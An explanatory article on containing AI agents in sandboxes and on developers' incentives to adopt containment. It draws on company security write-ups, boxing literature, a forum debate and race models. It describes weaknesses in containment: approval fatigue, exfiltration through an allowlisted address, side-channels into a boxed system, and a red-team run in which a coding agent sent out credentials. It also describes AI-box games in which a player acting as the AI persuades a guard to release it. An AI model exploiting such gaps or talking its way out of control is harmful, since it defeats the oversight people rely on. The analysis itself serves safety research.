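# Containment of AI systems and developers' incentives to adopt it

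## What containment restricts and what it can cost

Containment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means limiting what the system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Software and hardware enforce these limits from outside the model, which is the trained program that produces text or chooses actions. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program can access. Programmers used sandboxes long before current AI, for instance to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of a computer. Sandboxes matter more now because companies sell AI agents, systems that act through tools, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. An agent that can run a useful command can also run a harmful one, whether by mistake, because of an instruction hidden in a file it reads, or because its user asked for it.

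Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, make many of the decisions about how tight these limits are. Whether they will choose tight limits on their own depends a good deal on what they would have to give up, which includes several different things.

### Containment, supervision and training

Supervision means watching or approving an agent's actions, while containment limits what actions are possible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried both. Its *How we contain Claude across products* reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked the user's permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and paid less attention the more of them they saw. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the chip maker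 NVIDIA's in-house red team, also warns that users can become habituated to such requests. Anthropic has built a second model to approve actions in the user's place, but by the company's own figures it misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

Training a model to behave well changes what it tends to do, but not what it can do. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction among routine ones. The agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, the model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this. This is a company's account of its own product, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

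Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage a system could do with the access it has. Good training and supervision make a failure less likely, while containment limits the damage a failure can do without anyone having to predict its cause.

### From boxed oracles to working agents

The idea of containment began with AI systems that nobody had built. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found even this narrow design hard to control. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom later treated "boxing" as one way of limiting what an AI can do, which he distinguished from shaping its goals; a reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 13*, explains the distinction. Many people doubted that a box would hold a system much smarter than its keepers. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence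 Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) agreed that containment was no long-term solution, but defended it as a laboratory tool for testing a system before anyone trusts it. They also considered what researchers would tolerate. "Light" containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), has to be simple and convenient, because people who doubt that their project is dangerous will accept nothing else. "Medium" containment adds modest burdens that responsible researchers might accept. "Heavy" containment, such as limiting all output to a few yes-or-no answers, would make anyone who used it in a race fall behind.

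An oracle only answers questions, but customers pay for today's agents to act. The containment components are mostly those that Babcock and colleagues listed, but the people near the system have changed. The 2017 guidelines were meant for a very small staff, carefully screened and trained. Anthropic now designs Claude Cowork for office workers who cannot be expected to read a computer command or judge whether it is safe. Agents' access has also grown quickly. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

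### What developers can restrict

A developer can begin containment before the model exists by limiting the information used to train it. Babcock and colleagues suggested withholding books on psychology, negotiation and cybersecurity, manuals for the machine the AI runs on, and personal details of the researchers. They thought this more practical than ordinary secrecy, because researchers control everything that a contained system learns from. But a model trained without any information on cybersecurity cannot repair security holes. Babcock and colleagues also pointed out that a system meant to learn what people value needs information about people, and that the same information helps in manipulating them. Developers of general-purpose models train them on very broad collections of text, so they have largely given up this kind of limit, though they can still filter out particular subjects.

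A developer can also cap the processor time, memory and number of machines available to a job, and isolate each job from the others. *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's survey of the field (akingscote, 2026), puts these two limits at the bottom of a seven-layer stack, beneath files, network, credentials, rules on actions, and monitoring. Babcock and colleagues pointed out a difficulty specific to AI. Large systems run on many connected machines with graphics processors, and the software that drives those processors is hard to isolate because it needs deep access to the hardware.

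Limits on files can distinguish reading from writing. A user of Claude Cowork picks a folder and can allow the agent to read it, to read and write, or to read and write without deleting. Limits on the network, called egress control, restrict which outside addresses or services a contained system may contact. They may block all addresses or allow only those on a list. An outside researcher reported to Anthropic that files could leave Cowork through an address on the permitted list. Anthropic responded by checking the requests as well as their destination, and it now regards each entry on such a list as permission to use every function available at that address.

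File limits and network limits also depend on each other. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox, it explained that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys, and that without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

Credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens, can often stay outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot leak them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide to its coding agent Codex, the cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work. Anthropic's Claude Code offers another arrangement, in which commands inside the sandbox see a placeholder and a program outside swaps in the real key on requests to approved addresses. The agent can then use an account but cannot copy the key, although it can still misuse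 the account while it is working.

Finally, containment can limit an agent's contact with other agents, which can pass on errors and malicious instructions as well as results. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises customers to give separate environments to users or workloads that must not share data. A developer can also shield an agent by having a helper agent read untrusted material and pass on only structured facts. Anthropic warns that this backfires if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than it would have trusted the original material.

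### Four places where containment applies

During training, which customers don't see, a model may practise thousands of tasks in simulated workplaces and receive rewards for success. Every restriction burdens the developer by slowing training runs or ruling out some kinds of task, while some of the damage from an escape would affect people outside the company. An OpenAI developer quoted by akingscote agrees that sandboxing is important here but disputes that one can simply put the model in a sandbox, given how training environments work.

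Developers have their own reason to contain a model when they or outside testers measure what it can do, because a system that can tamper with the test makes the result worthless. Babcock and colleagues noted that disconnecting the internet does not prevent this tampering, so a test also needs barriers inside the laboratory. Containment takes the most work in tests that invite dangerous behaviour, such as tests of hacking ability, which also need networks, tools and targets. akingscote thinks ready-made sandboxes may be enough for a coding agent on someone's own machine, but that cyber evaluations need a whole system of controls, preferably built by the tester.

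When an AI developer's own staff use its agents, the developer benefits from their higher productivity but is also the first to be harmed by an accident. This should make it fairly careful, at least about damage to its own systems. For example, when OpenAI's employees use Codex, the company requires it to run in a sandbox, doesn't allow open-ended outbound access, and requires approval before it contacts an unfamiliar address.

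When a company sells an agent, its customers suffer from the agent's mistakes, but they can often change the settings. The default matters a lot because it applies when nobody makes a choice. Codex starts with network access off, while Claude Code's sandbox for commands is off until somebody switches it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. Business customers also have competing demands. Their security teams want agents contained, but some asked Anthropic why the virtual machine that isolates Cowork also blocked their monitoring software from seeing inside it.

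### A coding agent with one folder and no network

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its payroll program. The agent may write only in the project folder, has no network connection, and has nobody to ask for approval to go outside these limits. Codex's default settings are similar, except that Codex can ask a person for that approval.

| What the agent attempts | Result | Harm that the limit rules out |
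|---|---|---|
| Read, edit and test code in the folder | Works | None |
| Build the program with libraries already on the machine | Works | None |
| Download a new library | Fails | Fetching malicious code |
| Query the live payroll database on another machine | Fails | Altering or deleting salary records |
| Send a file to an outside address | Fails | Leaking source code or keys |
| Accept commands from an outsider over the network | Fails | Remote control of the machine |
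| Change startup files or programs elsewhere on the disk | Fails | Planting code that runs later, outside the sandbox |

NVIDIA counts both limits among its mandatory controls, largely because of harms like those in the right-hand column. With both limits in place, the agent can still ruin the payroll code, or write a flaw into it that does damage when somebody runs the program outside the sandbox. OpenAI reduces the first harm by making the project's version history read-only, which preserves earlier copies. The sandbox can't prevent the second, so a person or another program needs to check the code.

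Containment described as "no network" also restricts less than the phrase suggests. In most products the model runs on the provider's servers, and Anthropic reminds its users that even with isolation, the provider still receives the prompts and the files that Claude reads. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read nearly the whole disk, including stored credentials. The sandbox covers only commands, and the agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules. A user who wants one boundary around everything has to run the entire agent in a container or virtual machine.

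"Impossible" in the payroll example means impossible for as long as the sandbox works. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found critical ones from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. Anthropic reports that mature sandboxing products held up across its deployments, while the parts it wrote itself exposed flaws. Both findings can be true, since a flaw may exist for years before anyone or anything exploits it.

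### The four parts of the cost

Computing overhead is the extra processor time, memory and start-up time that isolation requires. It varies widely by method. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox adds little latency, while Cowork has to start a full virtual machine. Babcock and colleagues mention the extreme case of emulating a processor instruction by instruction, which makes everything run much more slowly.

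Containment also takes engineering work, which is harder to see from outside because it doesn't show up as a slower program. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, but any failure at start-up left the product unusable. It then moved the part that talks to the user outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved out some connected tools, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it was updated.

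The loss of capability, strictly speaking, consists of lost tasks, which a system can no longer do, or does worse, when it is contained. For example, the payroll agent cannot check the live database to see why last month's payments failed. Claude Code's documentation lists many smaller losses. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, does not work inside the sandbox, and most database programs cannot connect even to an address the user has allowed, because they do not use the only route out that the sandbox provides.

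Containment can delay both tasks and products. An agent may sit idle until someone approves a new address, and a company may hold back a launch until its boundary is ready. Containment can also save time overall. A tight boundary lets the user drop most approval requests, so a contained agent may finish sooner than one that must wait for repeated approvals.

Someone who tells a developer that containment "costs little capability" may therefore be right about computing power but wrong about which tasks the system can still do. The sandbox around the payroll agent uses almost no computing power, and the agent can still correct a formula inside it, but it can't investigate live payments. Babcock and colleagues anticipated this and proposed that a mechanism with no significant overhead should still count as medium containment, rather than light, for as long as it is incompatible with the tools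 that researchers find most productive.

Developers can recover some of the tasks that containment prevents by doing more engineering work, without loosening the containment. For example, OpenAI lets the cloud version of Codex install libraries during set-up, before it loses network access, and by default answers its web searches from a stored index instead of live pages. Exempting a troublesome tool from the sandbox takes less work, but it again increases the damage the system could do. If containment prevents few tasks in a finished product, either choice may be the reason.

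Computing overhead, engineering work and delay make up a safety tax, the extra cost of building or running a safer system instead of an equally useful but less safe one. The loss to rivals is the business a developer loses because it contains its systems and a competitor does not. This loss is separate from both the safety tax and the capability cost. A developer whose agent can do everything a rival's can may still lose customers by launching three months later, while a restriction that prevents an agent from doing many tasks might not lose the developer any customers if every competitor has the same restriction. So anyone who argues that even a selfish developer would adopt a sandbox if its costs were low has to specify which of these costs is low, and for which of the four uses.

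## The view that cheap containment will be adopted voluntarily

The most direct argument for voluntary containment appeared in *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, which a member writing as Noosphere89 posted on the online forum LessWrong on 25 December 2022. Noosphere89 argued that a sandbox can keep even a very capable AI system ignorant of the outside world without reducing its performance. In the comments, Noosphere89 predicted that "even selfish actors would sandbox their AIs".

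This went against the usual opinion on the forum. LessWrong's reference page, *AI Boxing (Containment)*, describes long-term containment of a very capable system as unlikely, largely because the system might persuade a human to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and Justin Corwin each explored this with a game in which one person plays the AI and another plays a guard who can let it out. Yudkowsky played five times and Corwin 26 times, and the guard gave in many times, but not every time. Yudkowsky has never published his transcripts, and a person pretending to be a superintelligence is weak evidence about a real one. Still, the game reflects people's fears, which were mostly about what a boxed system might send out. Noosphere89 was more interested in what information reaches the system, because one that has never learned anything about people should have a hard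 time manipulating them.

### What a sealed program can learn

Noosphere89 took the main idea from davidad, the name under which the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple posts. In *Side-channels*, published on 12 December 2022, davidad discussed the unintended routes by which information enters or leaves a computation. He accepted the common advice that outward leaks are inevitable, since anyone near a running computer can learn something about its work with a good clock, a microphone or a magnetic sensor. But he thought that developers could block inward leaks. If a program is a pure mathematical function, its result depends only on its inputs. The result is the same on any machine, so nothing in the calculation can reflect where it is taking place. The only information available to the program is what its inputs imply, and perhaps that its host has a certain amount of computing power.

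For containment to work, developers have to restrict both the training inputs and the sandbox. davidad's test for the inputs is whether they would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms followed the Bohr model, which physicists have long since replaced. Go passes the test because a system can learn the game by playing against itself, and the rules contain no facts about people or biology. A Newtonian physics simulator filled with randomly shaped objects is a more useful but riskier example.

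The sandbox must have error-correcting memory and no clock, network connection or source of random numbers. davidad wanted to remove anything that could make a program give different results on the same inputs, because such differences might carry information from outside. With both restrictions in place, he claimed, a system built for a particular task could not learn particular facts about subjects such as human psychology or virology.

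Hardware faults are a remaining gap, since a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. davidad cited measured rates of between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took one to three million device-hours. At most, that gives 0.06 expected faults. A training run a hundred times larger might have six. Noosphere89 argued that even these would be useless to the system, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learner can do better than chance on completely random data. One commenter pointed out that a flipped bit does reveal something about how the machine stores numbers, but agreed that this wasn't much information.

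Other readers doubted that anyone could build the sandbox. Rounding errors can reveal how a machine divided up a sum, and one reader thought that enough such clues might identify the type of processor. Another was sure that modern processors have many undiscovered flaws, some of which might serve as a crude clock. davidad replied that blockchain programs already have to run identically on every machine, and that engineers had found it straightforward to adapt an existing system to do this. He conceded that ordinary sandboxing products don't ensure that programs run identically. So even if he is right about everything else, this sandbox would take some engineering work.

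On speed, davidad expected "no noticeable performance penalty" compared with the best current practice. When many processors train a large model together and must combine their results in a fixed order, some sit idle while others catch up. But he noted that large training runs already accept much of this idling to reduce communication between machines. He gave no measurements, but the reasoning is plausible, and none of the objections to his post shows that the penalty would be large.

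However, the claim about speed concerns only the sandbox. A developer who also accepts the restriction on inputs gives up training on nearly everything that people have written, and davidad remarked that standard training collections such as Common Crawl, which consists of text copied from across the web, are not careful in the way he had in mind. Noosphere89 applied the phrase "no performance penalty" to the whole arrangement, and much of the disagreement in the comments was about whether that was legitimate.

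### STEM AI

When commenters asked what such an ignorant system would be good for, Noosphere89 pointed to STEM AI, a proposal Evan Hubinger had described in an overview of eleven proposals for building advanced AI safely. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal representations, to check that it was not modeling anything outside its sandbox. Such a model might be very good at science but lack the understanding of people that it would need to deceive them.

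STEM AI matters to the argument because it offers a contained system that could be profitable. Hardly any company would pay for a system that only plays Go, but one that designs materials or proves theorems could be worth a lot of money. If a system that knows nothing about people could earn a developer most of what an ordinary AI system would, even a selfish developer would have little reason to refuse to sandbox it.

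But STEM AI's restriction on inputs is much looser than davidad's. Real chemistry problems would look different in a universe with different atoms, so they fail his test. One commenter added that even if every problem looked abstract, the format and range of the problems would reveal something about human technology and psychology. The commenter still thought STEM AI much more secure than giving a system everything, and objected only to the claim that no information at all would get through. The commenter seems right, but then the guarantee no longer comes from mathematics. Someone would have to judge how much a system could infer from the problems and what it could do with that information.

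### Objections from the comments, and the replies

Noosphere89 made the prediction about selfish actors in reply to another commenter. That commenter saw the real difficulty as somebody else building an unboxed system with broader knowledge a year later, and complained that nobody had a plausible plan for using a STEM AI to deal with it. Noosphere89 answered that the other developer would box their system too, since doing so would be little or no burden. Another commenter replied that this would last until they wanted to improve medicine.

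The most careful version of this objection comes from a commenter who compared two teams. Team A's AI understands people, technology, the economy and language, while Team B's AI understands none of these. Even if both run at the same speed, Team A's can do many tasks that Team B's cannot, and the commenter thought this should count as a performance penalty. Noosphere89 replied that human technology was a fairly safe subject, and that developers might also be able to teach a boxed system about the economy safely. The commenter pointed out that this contradicted the octopus test, because an underwater species would have a very different clothing industry.

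The commenter then gave the example of designing a faster processor. A system doing this needs detailed knowledge of current factories and available tools, a description in English of what counts as a good processor, and preferably a conversation with the engineers about which compromises they would accept. A more capable system could also buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The boxed system could help with perhaps a few narrow optimisation problems that would look the same under different laws of physics, while the unboxed system could do the entire job. Noosphere89 conceded that this "might be a big concern", and suggested collecting evidence on how much a boxed model can do. The suggestion is reasonable, but it makes "no performance penalty" an open question rather than a premise.

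Another objection was that people would weaken the sandbox themselves. A system needs no facts about the world to do pure mathematics. It needs a lot of physics, chemistry and biology to cure cancer, and knowledge of how human society works to win an election or a war. The commenter expected competitors with newer and more complete data to win, so each would have a reason to let more data into the sandbox. Noosphere89 replied that a system for curing cancer would still be much safer than one for winning elections, because it wouldn't need models of human behaviour. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the relative safety of a system for curing cancer wouldn't reduce demand for one that can win elections.

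The same commenter expected that, as AI spread, someone less capable or less careful about sandboxing would eventually turn up. Noosphere89 again replied that the sandbox would be cheap, and that for STEM AI it would also be competitive. A low price helps with developers who are careful enough but unwilling to pay, but it helps less with incompetent ones, particularly when ordinary products do not provide the sandbox.

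Finally, a commenter thought that the plan could not work for any system that includes a large language model. Noosphere89 asked how such a model would learn the missing facts if developers had filtered them out of its training text. The answer was that removing everything the remaining text implies would be extremely hard. A single novel contains a good deal of psychology, and a collection of emails probably contains more. This objection has held up, because the agents that companies now sell are built around broadly trained language models. These products keep only the other half of the 2022 proposal, the limits on what a running system can reach.

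One sceptic joked that sandboxing an AI is trivial, since you can simply not run it. The point is that isolation is only worthwhile if the isolated system still does something useful. Noosphere89's best answer was that a contained system lets researchers test methods for making AI safe, see which ones fail, and try again without serious consequences. The system does not have to compete with any product to serve that purpose. Even the commenter who described the two teams, and who mostly thought Team B's AI would be useless, saw some value in using it for such tests.

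### Containment in place of approvals

A newer form of the view concerns agents that already know a great deal and are restricted only in what they can access. Anthropic says that a tight perimeter around an agent lets developers relax oversight. The company offers a ready-made isolated environment for Claude Code so that the agent can run without anyone approving each action.

The payroll agent, which can write in one folder and has no network connection, illustrates the reasoning. Without the boundary, a cautious company would want an employee to approve each command, because any one of them might send out salary records or damage another machine. The agent would stop each time it needed approval, and the employee could do little else. The boundary prevents both kinds of harm, so the employee can leave the agent working overnight and check the code in the morning. The company can also run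 ten such agents at once, which would be impractical if each kept asking for permission.

This changes the comparison a selfish developer makes. In 2022 the question was whether a contained system would be nearly as useful as the same system uncontained. In the newer argument, the developer compares a contained agent that works alone with an uncontained agent that keeps interrupting its user, and the contained one may be more useful. Customers would then pay for containment, so even a developer with no concern for the public would have a reason to offer it.

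Limits can also make companies willing to use an agent in more places. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that can read a database but not change it, which a business can deploy far more widely than one that can alter live records. More generally, Anthropic describes limits on damage as a condition for deploying very capable systems. It judged the potential damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great to release it in April 2026, and expects to release similar models more broadly as safeguards mature and defenders strengthen critical systems. If developers think this way, better containment would let them sell products sooner.

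A third option, however, is an uncontained agent that nobody supervises. It never stops to ask for approval, and it can do every task. Users who don't worry about accidents will find it the most convenient option, so the argument works only for users who would otherwise have insisted on approvals. Developers can also automate the approvals, as Anthropic has done with the second model that judges actions in the user's place. This keeps most of the speed and all of the tasks, but it misses some harmful actions that a boundary would have stopped. Anthropic presents it as a way to compensate where limits on the environment aren't available, but customers might equally see it as a reason not to bother with the limits.

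Anthropic's products are also evidence that tight containment makes AI systems less useful. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it does so on Anthropic's servers, in an environment that lasts only for the session. The company says this keeps the possible damage minimal but greatly limits what Claude can do, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files. Claude Code does have access to the user's files, command line and network, since Anthropic believes that coding agents are of limited use without it. The company evidently found that the most isolated arrangement was not good enough for its coding customers, so it chose to contain Claude Code less tightly.

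A boundary also cannot replace all supervision, since somebody still has to check the agent's work. Anthropic has noticed that experienced users approve more actions automatically than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. A boundary makes this way of supervising less risky by limiting what can go wrong before the user notices.

### Ordinary business reasons for safe products

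Companies in other industries spend money on safety out of self-interest. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why the same might be true of AI. Customers who know how safe a product is will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. Accidents damage a company's reputation and can lead to lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has selfish reasons to be careful.

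Askell and her co-authors also argued that a purely selfish company is close to the worst case. Many people at real companies care what their products do, and such motives nearly always favour safety. The co-authors all worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, so they were hardly impartial, but the point is fair. If containment would attract even a company that cares only about profit, it should attract actual developers more easily.

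These incentives work well for some kinds of containment. A customer whose coding agent deletes a year of work will notice, will know which company to blame, and will probably tell others. Askell and colleagues were less confident where customers cannot judge the risk. Most people cannot assess aviation software, and a complex model is similarly hard for them to assess. A buyer can see whether an agent finishes the job, but will find it much harder to tell whether its sandbox is effective. A developer can also underestimate the risk of its own product and so underinvest in safety, even if its customers would gladly have paid for more.

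Developers have even less incentive to adopt containment when the harm falls on outsiders. Askell and colleagues used the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as buyers. An agent that damages another company's systems likewise harms a party that did not buy it. Unless the law or public anger penalizes the developer, market pressure will not make it pay for the sandbox that would have prevented the damage. This is especially true during training, when no customer is involved.

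Askell and colleagues also listed reduced performance as a possible drawback of responsible development, giving the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars. They treated it as something a company weighs against the benefits, and did not assume it would be negligible.

### When low cost is enough

A selfish developer will adopt a sandbox if the harm it expects to avoid, counting only harm to the company itself, is greater than what it loses by using the sandbox. If it loses nothing, including tasks, engineering work and time, then even a small benefit is enough and Noosphere89's prediction is reasonable. If it only avoids losing speed, the prediction doesn't follow, because the developer may still be giving up tasks that customers would have paid for. davidad's argument supports the claim about speed. Nobody in the discussion showed that a boxed system could do the same work as an unboxed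 one, and Noosphere89 more or less conceded this.

How much usefulness a system loses through containment depends on what it is used for. A system that learns Go by playing itself loses nothing when its developer cuts off outside access. In a safety test, the developer wants a result it can trust and may be happy to give up other tasks to get it. A coding agent loses little when everything it needs is already in the folder, and may benefit from fewer interruptions. An agent that books travel or investigates failed payments is useless without outside access, so its developer has to decide which access to allow and cannot choose isolation just because it is cheap.

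davidad thought that his sandbox would add almost no overhead, but he wrote that neither of his restrictions "happens by default", which he attributed to a lack of understanding and interest. He urged people inside AI laboratories to argue for both. The small amount of extra computing power may therefore be less of an obstacle than having nobody in the company whose job is containment.

Within two months, a reader sympathetic to the technical case had given up on voluntary adoption. *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) holds that containment could work quite well, because developers can combine several independent barriers and an AI system would know very little about them, but doubts for non-technical reasons that people would use it. Microsoft had just released a version of Bing with direct internet access, apparently running on GPT-4, and free software already let anyone with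 a few graphics processors connect a language model to the web. The author expected developers to routinely connect far more capable systems to the internet, probably even during training.

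## The view that competition will loosen containment

An AI agent that can open a company's email, query its databases and place its orders is worth more to most buyers than one that can only edit files in a folder. If two developers have equally good models, either can win customers from the other by giving its agent more access, and the other must then do the same or lose business. On this view, developers will loosen containment even if the sandbox itself costs almost nothing and they would all prefer that everyone keep tight limits.

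### Why buyers prefer agents with more access

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern was replying to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that developers build "tool AI". A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which ranks the possible routes and leaves the driving to the user.

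Gwern thought that tools would lose to agents in any competitive market, because the person becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The more the software improves, the more a firm gains by removing the overseer. People also want directions only to reach a destination, so they would prefer an agent that takes them there. Gwern allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the change, but expected that "the pressure will always be there".

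The essay also briefly argues that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can choose not to act, in which case it is a tool, so it should do at least as well at everything. A similar argument could be made for broader access, but it would consider only what an agent can do for its user, since an agent that can reach a whole network can do everything that an agent confined to one folder can do. Access that an agent never needs still increases the damage it could cause, so a buyer who expects to pay for accidents may prefer the narrower agent.

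Gwern also claimed that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from and use outside software, databases and the internet. If so, containment would limit a model during training as well as afterwards. Language models are mixed evidence, since they learn mostly from fixed collections of text, without acting, and only partly from practice tasks.

Gwern was right that there would be demand for agents. The leading developers all sell them, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same reason, that users want them. But a contained agent, like the one that repairs the payroll program, is still an agent, so this demand doesn't mean containment will lose out. Competition threatens the agent's limits only if customers would pay for work outside its folder and another developer offers to do it.

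### An illustration with two developers

A small model can show how these considerations combine. It is only an illustration, with imaginary figures in millions of dollars.

Suppose that two identical developers each decide whether to contain their agents. Containment has a direct cost k, mostly computing, engineering work and delay, which a developer pays whatever its competitor does. It lowers the probability of a serious incident by q. If the incident would do harm h, and the developer would bear a share s of that harm through repairs, damages and lost reputation, containment saves the developer q × h × s on average. The developer may also get a private benefit b, for example because customers will pay more for an agent that doesn't keep asking for approval. Its net private cost is then

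n = k − qhs − b

If n is negative, containment is worthwhile as long as no customers leave. But if a developer contains its agents and its competitor does not, the developer also loses r to rivals, so it will contain them only if n + r is negative.

Suppose k = 13, q = 0.02, h = 2,000, s = 0.25 and b = 5. Containment avoids expected harm of 0.02 × 2,000 = 40, of which the developer would have borne 10. So n = 13 − 10 − 5 = −2, and each developer gains 2 if both contain. Suppose also that r = 6 and that any business one developer loses goes to the other. The table shows each developer's gain or loss relative to neither containing.

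| | B contains | B does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| A contains | A +2, B +2 | A −4, B +6 |
| A does not contain | A +6, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better without containment whatever B does. It gets 6 instead of 2 if B contains its agents, and 0 instead of −4 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so both run uncontained agents, and each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had contained them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders do far worse than the two companies because they bear three quarters of the harm. Their expected loss is 30 for each developer that leaves its agents uncontained.

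If the loss to rivals, r, is only 1, then n + r = −1 and both developers contain. They also both contain if r stays at 6 but their share of the harm doubles to 0.5, because n falls to −12 and n + r to −6. With the other figures unchanged, any share above 0.35 is enough. Lowering k, the direct cost of containment, can also work, but it has to fall from 13 to below 9. If r were more than 15, even reducing k to zero would not be enough. Noosphere89's prediction was mostly about k, and r can be large when k is small.

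The model leaves out a lot, including differences in developers' size and how they respond to each other over years. Nobody knows q with any accuracy. With more than two developers, a single uncontained competitor may take business from all the others.

### What the published race models found

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random level of capability, then chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI works safely instead of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and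 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The result depends heavily on how much a team can gain by skimping on precautions, which in the model depends on µ, the range over which capabilities vary. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race and skimping gains little. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a level of precautions equal to µ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a level of only 0.4, which makes the probability of disaster 60%. Halving the five teams' enmity raises their precautions to 0.8 and lowers the probability to 20%.

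Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2 again, their formulas give no risk of disaster when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Today's developers probably know roughly how capable their rivals are, which is closer to the public case, since they release models often and outsiders compare them within days.

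In this model, the race ends with a single winner, and only that winner can cause a disaster. In the market for agents, many companies sell at once, and an agent that escapes from the company in fifth place can still damage someone's systems. The model is therefore a better guide to why developers cut precautions than to how much harm results.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how cheaper computing power affects safety. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and the computing power it puts into safety improves its odds of avoiding a disaster. Better performance can also make safety harder to achieve. The parameter θ measures this effect, called the safety tax, which is higher when θ is higher.

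When computing power gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both safety and performance. For identical developers, this makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β, where α and β describe how quickly safety and performance, respectively, grow with the computing power used for them. If both grow with the square root of computing power, the threshold is 1. If a developer with a θ of 2 doubled the computing power it used for each, its odds of avoiding a disaster would fall by about 29%, because the added performance would increase the risk more than the added safety reduced it. With a θ of 0.5, its odds would improve by about 19%.

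This result concerns cheaper computing, which developers can use for both performance and safety. Jensen and colleagues make only the narrower point about cheaper safety that a developer who believes safety is cheap will think it needs to spend less on it. The same could easily happen with containment. A developer that trusts its sandbox may give the agent inside more valuable credentials, or move its security engineers to other work. Customers would then get a more capable agent, but the risk might not fall by much.

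Jensen and colleagues expect little or no safety tax where only safe products sell, as with driverless cars. But they distinguish performance gained through investment from performance gained through a company's choices about how its product is used. They do expect a safety tax with choices about use, such as allowing a self-driving mode on city streets as well as highways. Giving an agent wider access looks like the same kind of choice.

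They also found that safety approaches certainty if one developer gets computing power so cheaply that the others can't compete, because that developer no longer needs to race. Smaller subsidies can backfire by provoking the other developers to cut corners. They had a computer solve the model for many sets of values, so they describe these results as robust observations rather than proofs.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race that lasts many rounds. Safety precautions lower a developer's payoff each round and slow its progress, while unsafe developers risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of a setback is above about 78%, most developers end up safe. If the risk is below about 33%,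 most end up unsafe, and their average payoff is higher than if they were all safe. Between these figures, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but most still end up unsafe. When unsafe development is v times as fast, the upper boundary is 1 − 1/(3v) and the lower is 1 − 1/v.

Developers in this model will run a strikingly high risk. The lower boundary counts only the developers' own earnings, because a setback in the model harms nobody else. If an escaped agent can damage other companies, safe development is better overall at risks well below 33%, and the range in which developers' interests conflict with everyone else's is wider than the paper suggests.

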